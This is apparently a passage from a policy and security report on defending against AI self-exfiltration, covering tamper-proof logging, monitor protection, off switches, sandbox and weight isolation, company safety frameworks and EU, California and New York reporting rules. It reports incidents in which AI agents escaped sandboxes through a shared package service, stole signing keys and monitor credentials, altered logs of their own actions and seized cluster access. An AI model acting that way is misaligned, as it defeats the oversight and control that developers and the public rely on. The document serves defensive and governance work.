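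| Monitoring server | Its alerts, and the absence of alerts | Blocks that don't wait for an alert; a second monitor elsewhere |

The monitoring server is the easiest one to overlook, because a disabled monitor looks just like a quiet night.

vLLM's security guide is unusually clear about trust. Large deployments often use Ray, a program that spreads work over many machines, and the guide treats a whole Ray cluster as one trust domain. Anyone who can run code on one machine in the cluster gets as much trust as the main server. By default, vLLM also copies the main server's credentials to the other machines. An operator can hold some of them back, but the guide warns that this alone isn't a meaningful boundary, because access to the cluster already lets someone run code on all of it.

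If an intruder takes over one machine in such a cluster, the operator should therefore assume that the intruder controls the rest too. This arrangement is acceptable if the cluster does one job and runs on an isolated network, as the guide recommends, but it would be a bad one if the operator let agents run their own code there.

### Logs, monitors and off switches

An intruder who takes over a machine can alter or delete any logs stored only on it. METR found that agents in the July 2026 incident had altered records of their own actions. The usual remedy is to send each log entry immediately to separate storage, through an account that can add entries but can't change or delete them. The intruder can still send false entries but can't erase earlier ones.

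Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of public goals last updated in October 2026, sets a goal of keeping central records of all the company's critical AI development work by January 2027. AI would search those records for suspicious behaviour by people or by models. Every investigation would then depend on those records, so the people and agents they cover shouldn't be able to administer the system that stores them.

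Some monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, and they depend on other software to pass that reasoning on unchanged. Anthropic now signs all its internal token traffic, which helps it detect changes to the text in transit. So far, the signatures have caught one very rare and harmless glitch.

A signature is only useful while its key stays secret, and OpenAI's agents stole a signing key in July. Storing the key in a separate chip prevents that kind of theft. An intruder who controls the engine could still use the chip to sign false text, but output verification could catch this.

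Monitors also need protection from the agents they watch. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. OpenAI now advises security teams to assume that models may try to "attack the control environment itself". AI control researchers study how to supervise a model that may be working against its developers, and their methods need the same protection.

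An off switch is unreliable if it only sends a command to the machine it is meant to stop. An intruder who controls that machine can make it ignore the command, or can restart the job elsewhere. On 19 July, agents had administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster and could start new workloads on it. Staff therefore also need a way to stop the work from outside the cluster, such as cutting the power or disconnecting the network, without using any credential stored on it.

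### When do two controls count as two?

OpenAI recommends "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" for each thing a company wants to protect. A simple calculation shows why independence matters.

Suppose that each of two controls has a 10 percent chance of failing when an intruder tests it. If the failures are independent, both fail 1 percent of the time. Now suppose that half of each control's failures have a common cause, such as a stolen password that opens both. Let $c$ be the probability of the common cause, and let $q$ be the probability that a control fails by itself when the common cause is absent. Then

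$$P(\text{both fail}) = c + (1-c)\,q^2$$

With $c$ at 5 percent, $q$ is about 5.3 percent, because each control still fails 10 percent of the time overall. Both controls then fail about 5.3 percent of the time, more than five times as often as independent ones would. Adding a third control that shares the password would lower this only to 5.0 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for three independent controls. The company would gain more by removing the shared password than by adding the third control.

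OpenAI's test environment had a weakness of this kind, because one flaw in the shared package service could defeat thousands of separate sandboxes.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in its hacking tests, the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. When an outside tester's environment was open to the internet by mistake, there was little else to stop the models.

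Thiergart and colleagues apply the idea to the links between a company's sites. Their draft standard requires data to pass through two encryption devices in a row, each from a different manufacturer, so that a mistake in one manufacturer's design doesn't expose the link. Both devices could still fail for the same reason, such as an engineer making the same mistake when setting up each one. The US government guidance that the draft draws on also warns that more variety can add complexity and lead to mistakes.

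### What OpenAI changed and what it promised

OpenAI published a plan of action in its August 2026 technical report on the July incident. The plan assumes that an attacker may take over a workload, a service or a whole machine, perhaps through an unknown flaw. Its sections headed "Changes made" include both finished work and tools that OpenAI "is developing". The table shows which were finished when the plan was published.

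| Area | Done or in force | Under way or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | High-risk model code has to run in virtual machines | Isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach |
| Network | High-risk work can use only a controlled web cache, and only where it needs one; two separate layers of limits | Narrowing outgoing access across all research clusters |
| Package service | OpenAI removed it from the research sandboxes | |
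| Research model's weights | In restricted storage, with copies removed from their original locations | Changing the encryption keys |
| Monitoring | Monitors read models' reasoning in training, evaluations and internal coding | Covering every workload that has tools; more sensors and decoys |
| Shutdown | On-call staff can end experiments at any hour | A tool for stopping evaluations across the company; automatic shutdown if nobody answers an alert |

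The virtual machines protect the host from the code inside them, and the network limits protect everything else if a virtual machine fails. OpenAI applies these limits both at the sandbox and in the cluster around it. OpenAI has also added controls to stop workloads from changing their own limits, which is sensible because agents in July used stolen credentials to set up services that could have exposed some of its internal systems to the internet.

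OpenAI had already tried repairing the package service in early July, and agents found another way through it within days. Removing the service was therefore the safer choice. But agents still need to install software, and whatever replaces the service will need the same scrutiny.

During the repair, OpenAI also stopped giving new research workloads the credential that all the agents had shared. When thousands of agents share a credential, it is hard to tell which one used it, and cancelling it interrupts them all. A narrow credential belongs to one agent, works for one service and soon expires, so stealing it gives an attacker much less access. Narrow credentials follow the rule of least privilege, which says that each person or program should have only the access it needs.

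The new rules for handling alerts may matter more than the technical changes. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. If staff had met both targets on 19 July, they would have paused the tests about an hour after the alert instead of more than five and a half hours after it.

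The rule also changes the response to a real alarm. In June, responders understood what the agents were doing and still let the test continue. Responders should now have to pause a test in that situation. The rule will be less useful if staff get so many alarms that they start clearing them too easily. Anthropic reports a similar problem in its own training, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty tasks.

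Anthropic built a faster safeguard for its internal hacking tests. When a classifier detects that a model is trying to escape or has unexpectedly reached the internet, the safeguard blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is quick enough to prevent a single irreversible action, but only if the classifier detects the danger.

Anthropic started a company-wide security effort in April, three months before the incidents. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, made internal services verify each other's identity, and retired some shared services. It admits that this work largely did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside testers.

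### Keeping the weights out of reach

OpenAI's plan is mostly about research environments, while RAND's 2024 report is about securing the weights themselves. The security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to that summary, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimates which attackers could carry out each one, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and recommends defences that would roughly achieve each.

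SL5 is for a company facing the most determined attacks by the world's most capable attackers. Thiergart and colleagues compare such an attack to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their March 2026 draft is their nonprofit task force's first detailed attempt to specify SL5, with input from security staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. The task force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort with the same aim.

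The draft puts every system that needs direct access to the weights, including those for training and inference, in a "weight enclave", an isolated network at a single site. Only tested and signed code can run in the enclave, and AI models run their experiments elsewhere. An agent's newly written code therefore never runs on a machine that holds the weights.

This separation would help a great deal against self-exfiltration, although the draft is mainly about foreign states. The draft treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat and says many of the same defences should work against it. The first version has no measures specifically for misaligned models.

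A company's research know-how is also a valuable secret. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five levels to this knowledge and identifies 44 ways to attack it. Some of it could be explained in a short conversation, so even a very low cap on outgoing data wouldn't protect it.

Anthropic (2023), a running record of changes to the company's safety policy, includes plans from October 2024 for research tools that work without direct access to the weights. It also describes decoys, such as fake model weights. Employees have no legitimate reason to open a decoy, so any access is a strong sign of an intruder.

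In a May 2025 security report, Anthropic added controls on what software may run on employees' computers. In 2026, the company reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold weights. In October, it said it would soon deploy some inference systems in isolated environments.

Confidential computing is meant to protect weights while an engine is using them, when ordinary encryption no longer does, even if an intruder controls the server's operating system. In the design that Thiergart and colleagues want, it would work roughly like this:

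1. The AI chip uses a key built into its hardware to prove its identity and show what software it is running, a step called attestation.
2. If the software is approved, the chip gets the key to the weights.
3. The chip blocks the rest of the server from the relevant memory, then decrypts the weights and computes with them.
4. It encrypts any sensitive data again before the rest of the server can reach it.

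This would protect the weights from a dishonest data-centre employee or an agent that had escaped from a container onto the host. It would protect them much less from a flaw in the approved software, because attestation only confirms which program is running, and that program may still have bugs.

Thiergart and colleagues judge that current commercial chips don't yet meet all their requirements. New hardware features take years to develop, so AI companies have to ask chip makers for them early. Anthropic's *Previous goals* shows that a feasibility study of confidential computing was one of the company's candidate projects in February 2026. By April, the company had chosen two projects, a prototype of a highly secure research environment and a way to verify model outputs.

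### Patching and practising

Patching software promptly is one of the cheapest defences, and it might have prevented the container escape on 19 July. Anthropic's 2024 plans include restricting employees' devices that are missing critical updates until those updates are installed. Servers are harder to patch quickly, because an update may interrupt a long training run.

After a break-in, a company has to replace its keys and passwords as well as fix the flaw, because an intruder can still use what it has already taken, as agents did when they reused signing material on 19 July. OpenAI also reinstalled the machines it knew agents had taken over and began rebuilding the whole cluster.

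Patching can't prevent attacks that use zero-days, so OpenAI and Anthropic have their own models search for flaws first. OpenAI wants agents to test its defences continuously, because several harmless-looking changes can combine to open a gap. Anthropic asks outside testers to let a model try to escape before an evaluation begins. This trial should run without internet access, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic also asks them to confirm that each task can be solved.

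Staff also need to practise shutting models down. The alert on 19 July came at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, which may partly explain the slow response. OpenAI's planned protocol will specify who can decide to pause or end the work, and a drill would show whether staff can reach that person outside working hours.

A useful shutdown drill would measure the time from the alert to the end of the last job, then check for copies still running. OpenAI's July shutdown missed a low-traffic version of the research model, and a drill might have revealed this weakness beforehand. Staff should also practise without the cluster's usual administrator accounts, because an intruder may control them.

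### What the defences cost

The 2026 reforms took a lot of time from other work. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring, and paused most new product features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. If each engineer spent two months on the effort, it took about 25 person-years. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security.

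Training slowed again after the July incidents. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks and that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. At the end of August, some of Anthropic's high-risk training tasks were still waiting for manual review.

Some security measures also reduce performance. For example, vLLM can save time by reusing stored calculations when several customers' requests begin with the same text. A customer can exploit this to learn about other people's requests by measuring how quickly the server responds. Operators can prevent this by keeping each customer's stored calculations separate, but then vLLM has to repeat more of them.

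SL5 would be far more disruptive. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that it might make training across several sites infeasible, because weight enclaves at different sites can't be connected by a network. Staff would have to carry large data transfers between them on encrypted disks. One speculative idea in the draft is to do this every day to keep a training run synchronized.

The draft would also restrict employees. Only people with the highest clearance could enter the secure areas without an escort, and they would have to work in pairs. They couldn't bring in phones or other wireless devices, and some restrictions would continue after they left the company. Many researchers would probably dislike these conditions, and if only one company adopted them, it could lose staff to competitors.

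Anthropic has built prototype environments to find out how much isolated networks would reduce its productivity, but its October update gives no figure.

### Can software isolation be enough?

iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, a blog post by a specialist in Linux containers, states that "containers don't contain" because kernels have flaws. OpenAI's decision to require virtual machines suggests that it no longer trusts containers alone with high-risk work. It is harder to say whether virtual machines are good enough.

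The evidence so far is mixed. Of the two kinds of virtual machine in the Trail of Bits account, only the Firecracker microVM held. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through the package service, not by breaking out of a virtual machine.

Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. Models exploited some configuration mistakes but compromised nothing outside the sandbox. These results are encouraging, but they don't show what a more capable model could do.

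The best argument for software isolation is that defenders can attack it first. They can give their strongest model the sandbox's source code and have it search for flaws for weeks, while a model trying to escape has to work without being noticed. A small program such as Firecracker may have few serious flaws left after that. But the defenders have to find every usable flaw, and the next model may find one that the current model missed.

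Adding more layers of software helps less than it seems to, because a model skilled enough to break one layer may also be able to break the others. If there is a 10 percent chance that a new model can break every software barrier its developer has, then using five barriers still leaves a risk of at least 10 percent. A limit built into hardware, such as the cap on outgoing data that Thiergart and colleagues propose, doesn't share this weakness.

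In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October, it had built its prototypes and planned to move some inference systems into isolated environments, although it had not given physical security the same attention. Partial isolation therefore seems more practical than Anthropic first thought, but a fully isolated network for everyday research may still be years away.

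A well-tested microVM is probably enough for an agent that edits websites, but it is much riskier as the only barrier between a highly capable model and a company's most valuable weights. A company that can't yet isolate its whole research network can still keep agents' code and the weights on separate machines, with credentials that don't work on both.

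## What do company policies and laws require?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have policies for models that act against their developers' wishes, but only Google DeepMind's explicitly mentions a model exfiltrating itself. The reporting laws mostly apply after serious harm. If a model took over an inference engine in an internal test but no weights left the company's systems, the company would probably not have to tell any regulator in Europe, California or New York. This is least certain in Europe, because lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers such tests.

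### What the companies have promised

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists self-exfiltration among the risks that its protections for weights should reduce. A model reaches the framework's threshold for stealth and situational awareness when Google DeepMind can't rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. The company then reassesses the risk periodically and adds safeguards if it finds internal use too dangerous, but the framework doesn't set a security level for this threshold.

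OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the ability to survive, replicate and resist shutdown as a "Research Category", meaning that OpenAI studies this ability but has not set a threshold for it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with European and Californian law, sets tiers for loss of control. The top tier describes a model that can acquire resources despite active countermeasures and evade control in ways that monitors don't reliably detect. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

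In 2024, Anthropic downgraded its threshold for autonomous replication to a checkpoint that prompts further tests. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead covers sabotage by misaligned models that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely. Self-exfiltration could be part of such sabotage, and Anthropic's risk reports discuss it, but it has no threshold of its own.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
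|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant risk | Sabotage by misaligned models | Loss of control; self-replication as a research topic | Self-exfiltration; undermining human control |
| What calls for stronger security | Help with chemical or biological weapons; automated AI research | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | Help with weapons, hacking or manipulation; faster or automated AI research |
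| Internal use | Risk reports cover models much riskier than those already assessed | Large-scale use of models with High hacking ability; other use "in some cases" | High-risk internal deployments |
| Internal tests | No specific rules for test environments | Safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical | Weight security applies, but other safeguards aren't required for further development |

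Most of the security triggers depend on what a thief could do with the weights. Google DeepMind recommends a level slightly above RAND's SL2 for a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, because the company expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage from a stolen copy. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI progress, and SL4 for one that can replace any of its AI research teams. This order makes sense for theft by outsiders but suits self-exfiltration less well, because a model that is very good at hacking is also more likely to get past the weaker protections.

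OpenAI's 2025 framework warns that a model with High hacking ability that can also work independently for long periods might bypass sandboxing or monitoring, which would weaken OpenAI's control over every other risk. A model reaches the Critical level if, for example, it can develop working zero-day attacks on many well-defended systems without human help. The framework then requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

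That rule became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, but did not announce a complete halt. It also began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including in training and evaluations. Whether this followed the framework depends on whether OpenAI had already specified Critical-level protections, which the announcement doesn't make clear. Later that month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework.

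Companies can also weaken such policies. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. The 2026 policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It recommends security close to SL4 for models that can automate AI research, but Anthropic doesn't promise to reach that level alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. It would still delay development if it had a clear lead, or if all its main competitors had strong protections and it did not.

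Google DeepMind likewise says that the recommendation will work only if the whole field adopts SL4. The concern about competitors is reasonable, but it leaves both companies free to build a model without SL4 even if they think the model needs it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, also criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

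### The EU's code and the Commission's powers

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code's security commitments require a company to state which attackers it intends to stop, including insiders. The company must then protect unreleased weights, limit who and what can access them, and test its defences.

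The code covers self-exfiltration and sabotage by models under insider threats, and OpenAI's governance framework does something similar. Under "Insider threats", the framework lists staff screening, monitoring for unusual activity and sandboxes with "restricted egress by default". A commitment to restrict egress guarantees little by itself. In July, OpenAI's agents got out through a shared service even though their internet access was restricted.

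The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information from a company, evaluate its model, and require the company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about the summer's break-ins, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, so the October reports of an investigation referred to an earlier, less formal step.

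### Does the research exemption cover internal tests?

The AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before a company puts it on the market or into service. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disputed whether the Act covers the incidents. According to Stanciuc, they doubt that it does because the break-ins happened during testing.

According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act partly supports this view, because it requires developers to assess serious risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The exemption's wording favours the companies, but the purpose of the duty to assess risk favours the Commission. Neither side has yet had to defend its reading in a formal case.

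Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. If that model was already on the EU market at the time, OpenAI would find it harder to claim the exemption for it than for its unreleased model.

The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission might argue that a test that reached real companies counts, but the Act's wording seems to refer to planned trials, not accidents.

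The dispute matters for self-exfiltration because developers often test unreleased models with fewer safeguards than they use for customers. If the exemption covers all of this work, the Commission's powers would start only after some of the riskiest tests were over.

### Reporting in California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major company to detail its plans. Anthropic's framework covers sabotage by AI, loss of control and the protection of weights.

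According to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, developers must report incidents such as "a loss of model control or weight leaks" within 15 days, or within 24 hours in urgent cases. This leaves out some important conditions. The law defines a critical safety incident as one of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury
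- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour

A model could therefore copy all its weights to a machine abroad, and the loss itself would not be reportable unless someone was injured. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) counted any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. This rule is better because a government can do more if it is warned before anyone uses the copy to cause harm.

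Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and as of early December 2026 it was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Amendments brought its text closer to California's, so a loss of weights that injures nobody may not be reportable in New York either.

### Who would have to be told about an exploited flaw?

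Suppose an AI company is testing an unreleased model in its own data centre. The model exploits a flaw in the inference engine and controls a GPU server for two hours before staff disconnect it. Network records show that no weights left the data centre. Nobody is injured, and the model doesn't enter any outside system.

| Rule | No weights leave | Weights leave, but nobody is injured |
|---|---|---|
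| EU AI Act and code, if they cover the test | Probably no one immediately | The Commission's AI Office, within five days |
| California's SB 53 | No one, unless the model's deception meets the law's conditions | The same |
| New York's RAISE Act, once in force | Probably no one | Probably no one |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Not an incident, unless deception makes it one | A critical safety incident |

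The five-day deadline comes from the EU code, which treats the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. Even if no weights leave, the company may have more to do in Europe if the same flawed engine also serves a released model, because the incident could undermine its earlier case that the model's risks were acceptable. OpenAI's governance framework commits it to update its report on a model when that case is undermined.

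In California, the deception clause might apply if the model falsified the server's logs during those two hours to hide from staff. The company could reply that the test was designed to elicit such behaviour, which would be more convincing for a test of deception than for an ordinary hacking test. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so officials might eventually learn of the problem from those summaries.

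The companies' own policies would add little obligation to notify outsiders. OpenAI would investigate internally, then consider whether the law required a report or whether it should tell anyone else. Anthropic would have 30 days to publish an analysis if it determined that the model posed significantly more misalignment risk than any model it had already analysed. Google DeepMind aims to inform governments if a model has reached one of the company's critical thresholds and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

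None of these rules clearly requires the company to tell the engine's developers about the flaw. The company should still tell them, because other operators may be running the same version.

### Should outside testing be compulsory?

Without compulsory testing, companies largely decide what outsiders can examine, as OpenAI did when it set the limits of METR's investigation. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

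A legal requirement would also reduce the problem Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe, since no company would fall behind by being the only one to accept tests. Anthropic suggests that outside bodies should decide which developers must make a case for their systems' safety and whether that case is adequate.

Cost is a reasonable objection to a testing requirement, especially for small companies. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent, although that monitoring is continuous and a test would be occasional. A law could limit the burden by covering only the most capable models and by requiring a new test only after major changes to the model or its serving stack, instead of before every release.

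Companies also have good reasons to worry about confidentiality. A useful test of a serving stack might reveal unpatched flaws or how a company protects its weights, and outside testers can make mistakes, as Irregular did when it left a test connected to the internet. To limit these risks, testers could work inside the company's facilities and publish their conclusions without technical details. Anthropic plans a similar compromise for its outside reviews, where reviewers would see nearly everything but have to keep confidential information private.

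The last objection is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over the rules that govern it. GovAI describes company safety policies as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act, so the largest developers have already shaped the rules considerably. These developers could also favour tests that they can pass easily but smaller competitors can't afford.

Testers may become dependent on a few AI companies if those companies provide most of their income. Anthropic's policy rules out reviewers with a financial interest in the company, and warns against teams whose success depends entirely on companies like Anthropic. A law could go further by having a regulator choose the testers and pay them from a levy on developers. The regulator would still need enough expertise to recognise a weak test, and many people with that expertise work for the companies.
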